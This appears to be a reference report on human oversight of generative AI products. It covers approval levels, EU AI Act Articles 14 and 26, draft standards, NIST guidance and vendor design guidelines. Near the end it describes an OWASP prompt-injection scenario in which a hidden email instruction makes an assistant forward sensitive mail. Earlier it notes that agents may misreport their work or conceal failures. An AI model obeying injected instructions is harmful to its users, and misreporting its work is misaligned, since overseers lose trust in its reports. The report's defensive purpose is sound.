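# Human-in-the-loop design for generative AI products: how far best practices exist and what to rely on

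## Human in the loop, and what would make a practice established

"Human in the loop" commonly means that an AI system's output or action takes effect only after a person approves it. For example, a clerk reads a letter drafted by a language model before sending it, or a developer confirms a command before a coding agent runs it. The phrase is also used loosely for any human involvement. The more common term in laws and standards is "human oversight", which is broader and covers monitoring an AI system, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. Generative AI products produce text, code or other content and increasingly act for their users. Teams that build them want to know whether established best practices exist for this kind of check.

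Best practices for human-in-the-loop design exist as broad principles, but specific design rules that someone has tested and kept up to date are mostly missing. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that policymakers, developers and the organisations that deploy AI have converged on human oversight as a priority, and that products routinely tell users to review and double-check what they receive. They judge the mechanisms users would need to do this to be virtually absent. Their position paper includes no count of products, so this judgement rests on their reading of research and vendor guidance.

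Financial regulation offers a second sign. In May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) issued a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the tools as non-binding and non-prescriptive. According to the press release in Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026), IOSCO will next review "emerging industry practices" and has opened a survey to identify them.

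### What the phrase refers to

Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human gives feedback that a model learns from.

The machine-learning sense causes the most confusion, because it concerns a different stage of a product's life. Many models learn from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as "spam" or "not spam". In its framework for classifying AI systems, the OECD (2022) calls the person who adds these labels "a human in the loop". Labelling may improve the model, but the labeller cannot stop the finished product from giving a customer a wrong answer. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out that learning loops are not designed to provide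 oversight. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask first whether it refers to training or to use.

From here on, this report covers human involvement when a system is in use, both by people who approve a product's outputs and by people who monitor a running system and step in when something goes wrong. This kind of monitoring is usually called "human on the loop".

Even for systems in use, speakers define the terms differently. According to a Mondaq write-up of a London conference in September 2026, the McKinsey consultant Sagar Shah reserved "human in command" for cases where an agent takes no binding action without sign-off. He used "in the loop" for a person who takes part in the decision and can redirect the agent while it works. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human in the loop" to mean that the AI drives the process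 and calls on a person selectively, for instance when risk or uncertainty is high. The paper prefers "AI in the loop" where the person remains the main decision-maker and the AI only advises, and it argues that many products now sold as "human in the loop" fit this description instead.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a way to classify a product by what happens if the person does nothing, rather than by its label. The arrangement is human in the loop if no output can take effect until the person acts, and human on the loop if output takes effect unless the person intervenes. A compulsory sign-off counts as human in the loop however routine it has become. Reading the logs once a week is a weaker form of monitoring, since the reader can change how the system behaves in future but cannot undo what it has already done.

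A further case is the manager who is copied on everything but has no way to intervene. Wilson and colleagues distinguish an information loop, in which news reaches a person, from a control loop, in which the person's instruction goes back to the machine and changes what it does. A product team that promises human control has to build a control loop, although colleagues who keep each other "in the loop" mean only that they share information.

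### Four levels of human involvement

IOSCO's toolkit divides human involvement into four levels. These are convenient terms for design because each level is defined by who has to act before something happens. The definitions below follow the summary of the toolkit on Mondaq, and the product examples are illustrations.

| Level | What the system can do | Product example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in control | It cannot act on its own output. The person uses the output or ignores it. | A writing assistant suggests a paragraph in a side panel. |
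| Human in the loop | It acts only if a person approves. | A coding agent displays a command and waits for the developer to confirm it. |
| Human on the loop | It acts unless a person disapproves. | A customer-service agent schedules a refund and pays it after fifteen minutes unless a supervisor cancels. |
| Human out of the loop | It acts without human involvement. | A website chatbot answers visitors overnight with nobody watching. |

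The wording closely matches four levels of "action autonomy" in an OECD consultation draft (2021), which credited them to Endsley's 1987 aviation research. The four levels also descend in substance from the levels of automation in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). The computer acts at level 5 of that scale if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action.

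Baum and Laux draw the line between gate and switch at the step from level 5 to level 6. For a designer this is the largest step on the scale, because it reverses what happens when the reviewer is absent, though the older scale treats it as one more increment of machine authority. With a gate, refunds wait unpaid until someone reviews them, whereas with a switch the system pays them all, including the wrong ones.

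One product can sit at several levels. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. An email assistant also sits at several levels if it suggests wording, asks before sending and files newsletters unprompted. A specification that only calls the assistant "human in the loop" leaves out most of what a reviewer or auditor needs to know. Listing the actions the product can take, with a level for each, is more useful.

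Current practice appears to centre on human approval. In the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), participants agreed almost unanimously that human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move towards human on the loop. One participant, discussing the energy industry, wanted to build confidence in a system and then "incrementally release the human". Another, from defence surveillance, said this was not possible for lethal decisions because national law requires human responsibility for them. At the London conference, Shah predicted that most live use would involve sign-off or joint decisions for the next six to twelve months, and that more repeatable work would run under supervision within 24 to 36 months. These are expectations, and neither source provides measurements to show when a team can safely loosen its checks.

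A level also describes only the human's position. Baum and Laux stress that the person in that position needs information, competence and authority to oversee the system effectively. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that presents a system as safer because a human appears somewhere in it, without evidence that the human has any effect.

### Checking a draft and supervising an agent

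The reviewer's task depends heavily on the product. Older AI systems mostly produced one prediction or score at a time, and the reviewer judged whether it was right. A letter or report drafted by a generative system is harder to judge. Mitchell and colleagues note that long text and code often have no single correct answer to compare against, and that the system may present invented content as fact. But the draft is complete and doesn't change during review, so the reviewer can check it against the file at whatever pace the work allows. As long as the product sends nothing by itself, an error goes no further than the draft until somebody uses the text.

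An agent is a generative AI system that plans steps and carries them out with tools such as files, browsers or payment systems. Its supervisor has to judge the process while it runs. Suppose a sales team asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from a customer database. The agent searches the records, decides what counts as a duplicate, merges some entries, deletes others and reports that the work is complete. If it treats two customers with the same surname and postcode as one person early on, every later step builds on that mistake, but the final report is the same as it would be without it. A supervisor who reads only the report is very unlikely to notice.

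Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons why reviewing the final output does not suffice for agents:

- Agents can take costly or irreversible actions on the way to a result, such as deleting files, making private data public or carrying out unauthorised transactions.
- They produce intermediate steps faster than a person can meaningfully review them.
- They can misreport their own work, for instance by inventing a tool, misstating what a real tool returned or concealing a failure.
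- The supervisor is usually also the user, who has a task to finish and must judge the safety of each step at the same time.

Testing before release reduces these problems, but a flexible agent still needs supervision while it runs because its developers cannot list every sequence of actions it might take. This supervision has its own difficulties, including approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many similar requests.

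Draft reviewers and agent supervisors are both prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output and overlook evidence against it. For example, an accountant may accept a figure from software that they would have questioned from a trainee, even though an invoice open in the next window contradicts it. Carelessness is only part of the explanation. Users of a system that is usually right learn that checking seldom finds an error, and a fluent answer looks like one that has been checked. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish a related effect, anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view.

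Regulators know about the problem, and the EU AI Act's oversight duty refers to it. In the passage from its toolkit quoted on Mondaq, IOSCO says that placing a human overseer at the right points is "widely considered as an effective measure", but that overseers may rely too much on the AI and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately. IOSCO leaves each firm to work out how to make the oversight effective.

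### Four tests for an established practice

Advice on human checks comes from legislators, standards bodies, software vendors, consultants and researchers, and much of it uses the words "best practice". To sort it, this reference applies a yardstick of its own. A practice counts as an established best practice if it passes four tests:

1. **A body with standing has written it down.** A buyer, an auditor or a new employee can then look up what the practice requires.
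2. **Independent sources share it.** Organisations with different interests recommend or require the same thing, which guards against taking one vendor's habit for a norm.
3. **Evidence shows that it works.** Someone has measured the result that the practice promises, or has derived the rule from such measurements.
4. **It is current for the product in question.** Sound advice on reviewing a credit score may be of little use to the supervisor of an agent.

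The third test excludes the most advice, but it is worth insisting on because adding a person to a system can make its decisions worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creation tasks showed gains. A team therefore cannot assume that a human check helps without measuring it.

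Few practices in software design pass all four tests, but some do. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which explain how to make websites usable for people with disabilities, are a good example. Their publisher is the World Wide Web Consortium, the main standards body for the web. The guidelines consist of success criteria, each worded so that a tester can decide whether a page meets it. The criterion on text contrast shows how exact they can be. A tester computes

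(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on white reaches the maximum of 21. Ordinary text needs at least 4.5 to meet the middle of three conformance levels. The grey with the colour code #767676 scores 4.54 on a white background and passes, while the barely lighter #777777 scores 4.48 and fails. Other criteria need human judgement, such as whether the text description of an image serves the same purpose as the image, but they too put a definite question to the tester.

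On the second test, US federal rules and the European standard for accessible digital products both incorporate the guidelines, and the International Organization for Standardization has published them as its own standard.

The evidence is strongest for criteria like contrast. Earlier display standards recommended a contrast ratio of 3 for readers with ordinary vision. The consortium multiplied this by 1.5 to make up for the contrast that people with moderately low vision lose, which gives 4.5. The guidelines pass the third test, though the consortium warns that even full conformance will leave some people without access.

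The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines meet the fourth condition by having dated versions. Version 2.0 appeared in 2008. Version 2.1 added criteria for mobile devices in 2018. Version 2.2, published in 2023, set a minimum size for buttons and other targets, and dropped a criterion on the syntax of page code that better browsers and assistive software had made unnecessary. A team can state which version its product meets, and a customer can check the claim years later.

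IOSCO's four levels do less well by the same criteria. A recognized body wrote them, and they are recent enough to cover agents. The OECD uses nearly the same definitions, although Shah's three models show that practitioners use the same words for other arrangements. The levels provide little evidence that the checks work, because they classify checks without giving the share of errors that any level prevents. A product team can use them to describe a refund approval step precisely, but will have to test the step to learn whether it stops bad refunds.

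## What laws and formal standards say about human oversight

The EU AI Act is the first document to check because it is the only one of the main texts on human oversight that can legally bind a product team. It requires effective human oversight of AI systems in certain high-risk uses but leaves the method largely to the companies involved. The European standard that would give more detail on the method is still a draft. The international standards and the framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are voluntary. Neither the Act nor NIST's framework specifies how many errors a reviewer should catch or how many cases one person can review in a day.

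### Article 14: what the overseer must be able to do

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers, who put an AI system on the market or into service, and deployers, who use it professionally. The Act also binds providers based outside Europe if they sell into the Union (scope article, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Article 14 applies mainly to providers. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider builds some oversight measures into the product and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. Both kinds must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

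The article then lists five abilities that the provider must give the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate". A hypothetical example is a recruitment assistant that uses a language model to read CVs, summarise each applicant and propose a shortlist.

The recruiter must be able to understand what the assistant can and cannot do, and to monitor its operation for anomalies and unexpected performance. For instance, they would need to know that it misreads CVs laid out in two columns. They would also need to see results across many cases, because they could not detect a sudden fall in the number of women on the shortlists from any single summary.

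The second ability is to remain aware of automation bias. This wording is weak because a notice on the screen might satisfy it literally, yet a recruiter who has read the notice can still accept the twentieth shortlist without opening a CV. This point does not require the provider to measure or reduce the bias, but the general requirement that oversight be effective is a good reason to do both.

The person overseeing the system also needs to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. If the assistant gives an applicant 82 out of 100, the recruiter has to know whether the number measures similarity to the job advertisement or something else. Generated explanations need particular care, because a reason the model writes for its own ranking is also generated text and may not describe what produced the ranking.

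The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A product has to support each of these actions differently. A recruiter disregards the shortlist by going back to all the applications, and overrides it by moving a name up or down. Reversing is harder to provide for, because once the assistant has sent rejection emails, the recruiter can send a correction but can't recall them.

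The last ability is to intervene or to stop the system, with a "stop" button or similar control, so that it halts in a safe state. For an assistant that only drafts text, closing the window is nearly enough. However, an agent moving applicants' records between two databases might lose data if it halts after deleting an old record and before saving the new one. Its provider has to work out before release where the agent can safely stop.

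None of this requires the provider to make the system wait for approval. In Baum and Laux's terms, a switch can satisfy the five abilities as well as a gate can. Article 14 requires a gate only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This is the article's strictest human-in-the-loop rule, but few generative products use the technology it covers.

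AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has a guideline devoted to Article 14, based on the June 2024 text. The Commission must issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and a 2026 amendment extended this requirement to cover deployers' duties.

### Article 26: what the deployer must add

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this sentence.

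Each of the four conditions can fail separately. A recruiter may know the job well but have no training on the assistant. Another may have the training but lack authority, because they need a manager's permission to depart from the shortlist. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams in practice point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether anybody taught the reviewer what to look for or gave them time to look.

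Deployers must also use the system according to its instructions and monitor how it runs. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. VDE, a German technology association, treats suspension as part of the deployer's oversight task, along with carrying out the oversight measures and checking the input data.

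The instructions for use connect the two articles. If the provider of the recruitment assistant writes that a recruiter must read every CV before rejecting an applicant, the deployer, here the employer, has to staff that work. This makes sense because only the employer can organise its own recruiters. It also lets a provider sell a fast product whose safety depends on slow checks by the employer's staff. A buyer should therefore read the oversight instructions and estimate the hours of work they require before signing.

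McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that the law requires a competent human, but nobody explains how to meet the requirement or who the person should be. This is a largely fair description of Articles 14 and 26. They set no workload limit, minimum time per case or qualification, and Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The wording is probably so general because it has to cover both exam marking and border control.

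### When the duties apply, and to which products

The original date for most high-risk duties was 2 August 2026. Six days before it, on 27 July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and moved it. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the National Law Review, these areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.
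- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product safety law, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market before its compliance date is subject to the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A team that replaces the underlying model every few months should not count on the exemption for older systems, because each replacement may well be a significant change.

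Most generative AI products fall outside the high-risk rules, because the classification depends on a system's purpose, not its technology. Drafting emails, summarising meetings and writing code are not among the purposes listed in Annex III. The IAPP contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with systems that rank job applicants, route insurance claims or assess creditworthiness. Both kinds may run on the same model. The claim that most products fall outside the rules is inferred from how these categories work, not from a count of products.

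Even within a listed area, the Act exempts some systems that do only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment, unless they profile people. The provider has to document why the exemption applies. A shortlist that determines which CVs a recruiter opens does more than prepare material, though many teams will be tempted to claim the exemption for it.

A general-purpose product can also become high-risk when another organisation changes its intended purpose. For example, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants may take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. The Omnibus includes codes for the bodies that assess conformity, with one for generative AI and another for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", which indicates that some generative systems were expected to be high-risk.

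Teams outside the high-risk rules still have some obligations. The Act's article on AI literacy, which the Omnibus softened, requires all providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and staff would include reviewers. Data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain decisions that a company makes about them solely by automated means. Neither rule describes a checkpoint for human review. For a low-risk writing assistant, Article 14 is still useful as a voluntary list of what a reviewer needs to be able to do.

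### The draft European standard

A provider who has to show that a system meets Article 14 would normally look for a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Following one gives the provider a presumption of conformity: authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but without one, each provider has to argue from the wording of the law alone.

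The planned standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3:2026, is a draft. A working group of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for it. DIN, the German standards body, released the English text as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026. According to the scope statement in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British entry for the same draft, the standard will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for providers, and is not specific to any sector. Older material can be misleading because the committee first planned to cover oversight in Part 1 of the series, together with logging and transparency.

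Only the draft's headings are free to read, and they show which topics it covers but not what it requires. Most of them follow the wording of Article 14 closely enough to be matched to it. The pairing below is based only on that wording. The official correspondence is in an annex to the draft.

| Subject in Article 14 | Headings in prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the system's operation | Retrospective review measures; alert-triggered intervention measures; continuous monitoring measures |
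| Awareness of automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias |
| Interpreting the output | Output interpretation support; training material for designated persons |
| Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output | Disregard; override; reverse |
| Stopping in a safe state | Safe state transition |
| Measures left to the deployer | Conditions and documentation; limitations on residual risk; notifications |
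| Two-person check of biometric matches | Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs; manual reviewer independence mechanisms |

The three kinds of measure in the first row would look quite different for the customer-service agent that pays refunds. In the ordinary sense of the words, retrospective review would mean that a supervisor reads a sample of last week's refunds. Alert-triggered intervention would mean that the supervisor gets a message when a refund exceeds €500 and can then block it. Continuous monitoring would mean watching the refunds as the agent makes them.

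That list of measures doesn't include approval before an action takes effect. Judging by their names, the three general categories are closer to human on the loop. The draft may cover approval under another heading, and the biometric clause on "unreviewed identification outputs" sounds like an approval requirement, but a team designing an approval step can't count on the future standard to describe one.

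DIN's table of contents also lists risk management headings with no direct counterpart in Article 14, including "Reaction timeframe", "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", "Overload and conflict" and "Review of oversight assignments". Even without knowing the clauses, a team can use these headings to check its own product. If the refund agent waits fifteen minutes before it pays, the team can ask whether the supervisor can read and judge an alert in that time, including at lunchtime, and how many alerts can arrive in that time before some go unread. If nobody can react fast enough, the product needs a limit that works without a person, such as a cap on the refund amount.

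Page counts roughly indicate how much weight each subject gets. The clause on automation bias, including the part on testing, takes up less than a page, while the clause on remote biometric identification spans three. Length is a poor measure of quality, but so short a clause is unlikely to give a team a detailed test protocol for automation bias.

DIN listed the public enquiry as open until 7 October 2026, and its entry gives no result. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Under these measures, a draft that passes the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. The first edition could therefore stay close to the draft, which DIN already sells from €105.20. The draft is probably worth buying for a provider with a high-risk product due in 2027.

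EN 18229-3 would create a presumption of conformity only after it is published and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Until then, a supplier's claim that a product "complies with EN 18229-3" is at most evidence of careful work. The same CEN and CENELEC committee is preparing an overview of how its standards fit together, titled *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. It will contain no requirements and will never give a presumption of conformity.

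### International standards

ISO and IEC, the two main international bodies for technical standards, are writing *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025, ISO/IEC 42105). It covers human control and monitoring throughout the life of an AI system, for all types of organisation. It extends an earlier technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of AI systems.

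ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance, not requirements, so an auditor cannot pass or fail a product against it. A company that follows it may well improve its oversight, but a customer could not hold the company to the guidance unless their contract turned it into specific obligations.

Work on ISO/IEC 42105 began in August 2023, and a twelve-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025. The ballot closed on 16 February 2026, according to the German catalogue entry. Neither that entry nor the Serbian one lists the standard as published. A draft can still change after the ballot, so if a source quotes ISO/IEC 42105 as a finished standard, it is worth checking its stage in the ISO catalogue.

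ISO/IEC 42001 is further along and better known. ISO and IEC published it in 2023 as a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. According to CEN and CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025), it applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI in them. CEN and CENELEC have been adopting it as a European standard, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition.

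Independent auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, which makes the standard attractive in procurement. A certificate shows that the company has a working process for managing AI, but not that the approval screen in one of its products stops wrong payments. For example, a certified company could review its refund agent every quarter, record the risks and assign an owner to each, while the supervisor approves every refund unread. Buyers should still ask for test results on the approval step itself.

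CEN and CENELEC are preparing a quality management standard for the AI Act, prEN 18286, which is separate from ISO/IEC 42001.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

In the United States, the usual reference is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. It is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it binding. Its recommendations are worded as outcomes an organisation should reach and grouped under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage).

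Several of these outcomes concern oversight. Under "govern", the organisation defines and separates the roles of the people who work with an AI system and those who oversee it. Under "map", it defines, assesses and documents its oversight processes. Under "manage", it has a way to override, disengage or deactivate a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and the people responsible for doing so know it is their task. This outcome resembles the AI Act's stop button. The framework doesn't specify what a good oversight process looks like, so a company where a trained reviewer checks each case and one where someone briefly checks the logs once a month could both document their processes.

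The Generative AI Profile, which NIST added in July 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests more than 200 actions to address them. One of the risks, "human-AI configuration", covers automation bias and over-reliance, as well as the opposite problem of people rejecting good output because a machine produced it. The profile is the document here most clearly about generative products, and teams can use it to find risks they have overlooked. They still have to choose which actions to take and set any thresholds themselves.

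Early in 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced a separate initiative on standards for AI agents, with security and identity among its main subjects. Identity matters to human oversight because if an agent logs in with its user's password, nobody can tell from the records whether the person or the agent deleted a file. A rule that requires approval only for the agent's actions then becomes hard to enforce. Even with a good identity standard, a team would have to decide which deletions need approval.

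### Do oversight mandates make flawed tools acceptable?

All these documents assume that an AI system is safer when a person is able to oversee it. Ben Green disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on how public bodies may use algorithms, for example to help decide on bail or welfare. The policies restricted fully automated decisions, or required officials to keep their discretion or contribute meaningfully.

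Green's argument starts from evidence that people tend to defer to such tools and are poor at telling their good advice from their bad, and that explanations do not reliably help. If overseers cannot do what the policy expects of them, the policy does not protect anybody. Green also argues that it does harm. A public body can defend a tool that would be unacceptable on its own by pointing to the official who has the final say. When a decision turns out wrong, that official takes the blame instead of those who built or bought the tool.

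He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before a public body adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives should then review the justification and approve or reject it.

This carries over only partly to generative products. Green wrote about government, where people often can't go elsewhere, and much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A judge can't check such a prediction when making the decision, whereas a clerk reviewing an AI-drafted letter can check its dates against the file. The AI Act also treats oversight as one layer among several, for risks that persist after a provider has met the other requirements, which include accuracy and risk management. A provider cannot lawfully use a human reviewer as a substitute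 for meeting those requirements.

But the core of Green's objection applies well beyond government. A vendor who adds "always review the output" to an unreliable product does what Green describes. Article 14 alone does little to prevent this, because it requires awareness of automation bias but not proof that awareness helps.

The draft European standard could address part of this. Its clause on testing for automation bias would meet Green's demand for evidence if it requires providers to observe whether overseers catch errors and to act on the result. Testing only whether overseers know what "automation bias" means would not be enough. The heading "limitations on residual risk", listed among the clauses on deployers' measures, might limit how much danger a provider can leave for the customer's staff to catch. The clause on technical infeasibility at least covers cases where a person cannot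 step in in time. How much any of these clauses achieves depends on their wording, which the headings do not show.

No heading covers whether the tool should be used at all, or public approval. The AI Act addresses these questions a little elsewhere, by requiring public bodies and some private deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe their oversight measures, but they carry it out themselves, without a vote.

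A harmonised standard could strengthen the effect that Green criticises. Once the Commission cites it, a provider who follows every clause benefits from a presumption of conformity, whether or not the overseers at a particular customer catch anything. If the clause on testing is demanding, that presumption will be some evidence that oversight works, but if the clause is a formality, the standard will make weak oversight easier to defend than it is today. The testing clause is therefore the first one to read when the final text appears.

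### The documents against the four tests

There is broad agreement on paper that an organisation should decide who oversees a system and give that person a way to override or stop it. Both EU law and NIST's framework include this principle, though they were written by bodies with different powers and interests. The principle passes the first two tests for an established practice, but the individual documents are weaker on evidence and on fit with current products.

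| Document and status at the end of 2026 | Written down by a body with standing | Shared by independent sources | Shown to work | Current for generative AI and agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26. Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Yes, for the general abilities | No. The articles set no measure of success | Partly. The wording fits any technology, but most generative products fall outside it |
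| prEN 18229-3. Draft; no enquiry result listed | Not yet | Partly. The headings follow Article 14 | Open. It has a clause on testing for automation bias | Recent, but no heading mentions generative AI or agents |
| ISO/IEC 42105. Draft guidance; publication not confirmed | Not yet | Partly. It shares its subject with the European draft | Open. The scope statement promises guidance and no measurements | Recent; covers AI systems in general |
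| ISO/IEC 42001. Published in 2023; voluntary, open to certification | Yes, for managing AI in an organisation | Yes, with European adoption | No. A certificate does not measure a product's human check | Partly. It applies to any AI, without rules for a particular checkpoint |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework. Published in 2023; voluntary | Yes | Yes, for roles, override and shutdown | No. It lists outcomes without thresholds | Partly. It is older than most agents |
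| NIST Generative AI Profile. Published in 2024; voluntary | Yes | Yes, on automation bias as a risk | No. It suggests actions without showing how well each one works | Yes for generated content, less so for agents |
| NIST work on agents. Initiative announced in 2026 | Not yet | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | Yes, in its subject |

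## The guidance product teams use in the meantime

A team that releases a generative product in late 2026 can find plenty of advice on human checks outside the formal standards. Software companies publish design guidelines, security specialists list common failures, public authorities describe controls for agents, and consultancies sell methods for organising reviewers. These sources largely agree on the controls a person needs, and most recommend closer review for riskier actions, but they rarely give numbers. A designer who wants to know how large a refund must be to need approval, or how many refunds one supervisor can check in an hour, will probably have to work it out.

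### Design guidelines from software companies

The best-known set comes from Microsoft. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi and colleagues condensed more than 150 recommendations from research and industry into 18 guidelines. They ordered them by when they apply: at first use, during normal interaction, when the system gets something wrong, and over time. These matter most for a human check:

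- Make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it.
- Let users dismiss unwanted output easily.
- Let users edit, refine or recover easily when the system is wrong.
- If the system is unsure what the user wants, have it ask or do less.
- Explain why the system did what it did.
- Give users overall control over what the system monitors and how it behaves.

Small design choices can matter a lot for the guideline on correction. Correction is easy if a clerk can change one wrong date in a drafted letter and keep the rest, but if the clerk has to write a new prompt and gets a completely new letter, they have to check the whole text again.

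Microsoft's researchers validated the guidelines in several rounds. They tried out an early version themselves, then asked 49 design practitioners to look for places where 20 popular AI products followed or broke each guideline. Experts then reviewed the revised wording. This is more testing than most design advice receives. It shows that practitioners can understand the guidelines and apply them to many kinds of product, but not that users catch more errors when a product follows them.

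Li and colleagues came closer to measuring an effect in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (2022). They gave people descriptions of products that either followed or violated a guideline, with the AI performing well or badly, and asked for their impressions. The answers can help a team decide which guidelines to apply first. But a user can like a product and still miss its mistakes, so the guidelines still don't meet the third test for an established practice, which is evidence that they work.

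Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, first published in 2019, starts earlier in the design process, with whether a product should automate a task or help a person do it. It then covers explanations, feedback, user control and recovery from errors. That order is useful for designing human checks because a team that first decides which parts of a complaint reply an employee should write is less likely to rely on an approval button added at the end.

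IBM's *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024), by Weisz and colleagues, is specifically about generative products. It has six principles, including designing for appropriate trust and for imperfect output. One of its strategies is to add friction, a deliberate extra step that makes the user stop and think before accepting a result. Weisz and colleagues developed the principles from the research literature and designers' feedback, compared them with existing applications, and used them in designing two products. As with Microsoft's guidelines, this is evidence that designers can use the principles, but it doesn't measure how many errors are caught.

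Apple and SAP publish advice for people who design for their own platforms. The page on generative AI that Apple added to its *Human Interface Guidelines* in 2025 advises designers to keep people in control and let them dismiss or revert results. SAP's *Designing Safety into Generative AI Experiences* recommends providing a way to pause or correct the system, requesting human verification in uncertain cases, and recording what the system produced. It doesn't define "uncertain", though deciding which cases count is the hard part for a team that has to program the request.

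Company guidelines differ on what explanations are for. SAP's example is a banking assistant that recommends a loan and points to the customer's rising income, saving habits and improving credit score. SAP says such explanations can increase trust, but this one gives only reasons to accept the loan, so a customer who can't afford the repayments would find nothing in it to make them reconsider. IBM's principle of appropriate trust is a better aim for a human check, because the reviewer should trust sound output and distrust faulty output.

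Few of these guidelines deal with agents. Microsoft's 18 guidelines and IBM's six principles appear in research papers, whose text is fixed, and were written before most companies used agents. SAP's page does not mention agents. Google's guidebook grew out of products that predict or recommend. Apple's advice on reverting results is useful for agents but does not cover supervising a long series of actions.

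Adobe Design's *How to adapt your design practice for the age of generative technology* goes further, dividing an interaction into four phases: prompt, plan, show and next. In the plan phase, the user can edit the system's approach and assumptions before it starts a multi-step task. The sales team from the earlier example could then see that the agent is going to merge any two customers with the same surname and postcode, and change that rule before the agent alters any records. Adobe's designers draw on their own product, GenStudio, and give no test results. The pattern is still sensible to copy for agents, because a wrong assumption is easiest to correct before the work begins.

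### Security lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes lists of the main security risks in software. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models includes "excessive agency", which means a system can do more damage than its task justifies. The entry attributes this to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy.

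One of OWASP's scenarios is an assistant that summarises incoming email. Its developer connected it to the mailbox with a tool that can also send messages. An attacker emails the user a hidden instruction to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it, and the assistant obeys. Three changes would each prevent the theft:

- **Fewer functions:** the developer uses a tool that can only read mail.
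- **Fewer permissions:** the assistant logs in with read-only access.
- **Less autonomy:** the user reviews every outgoing message and presses "send".

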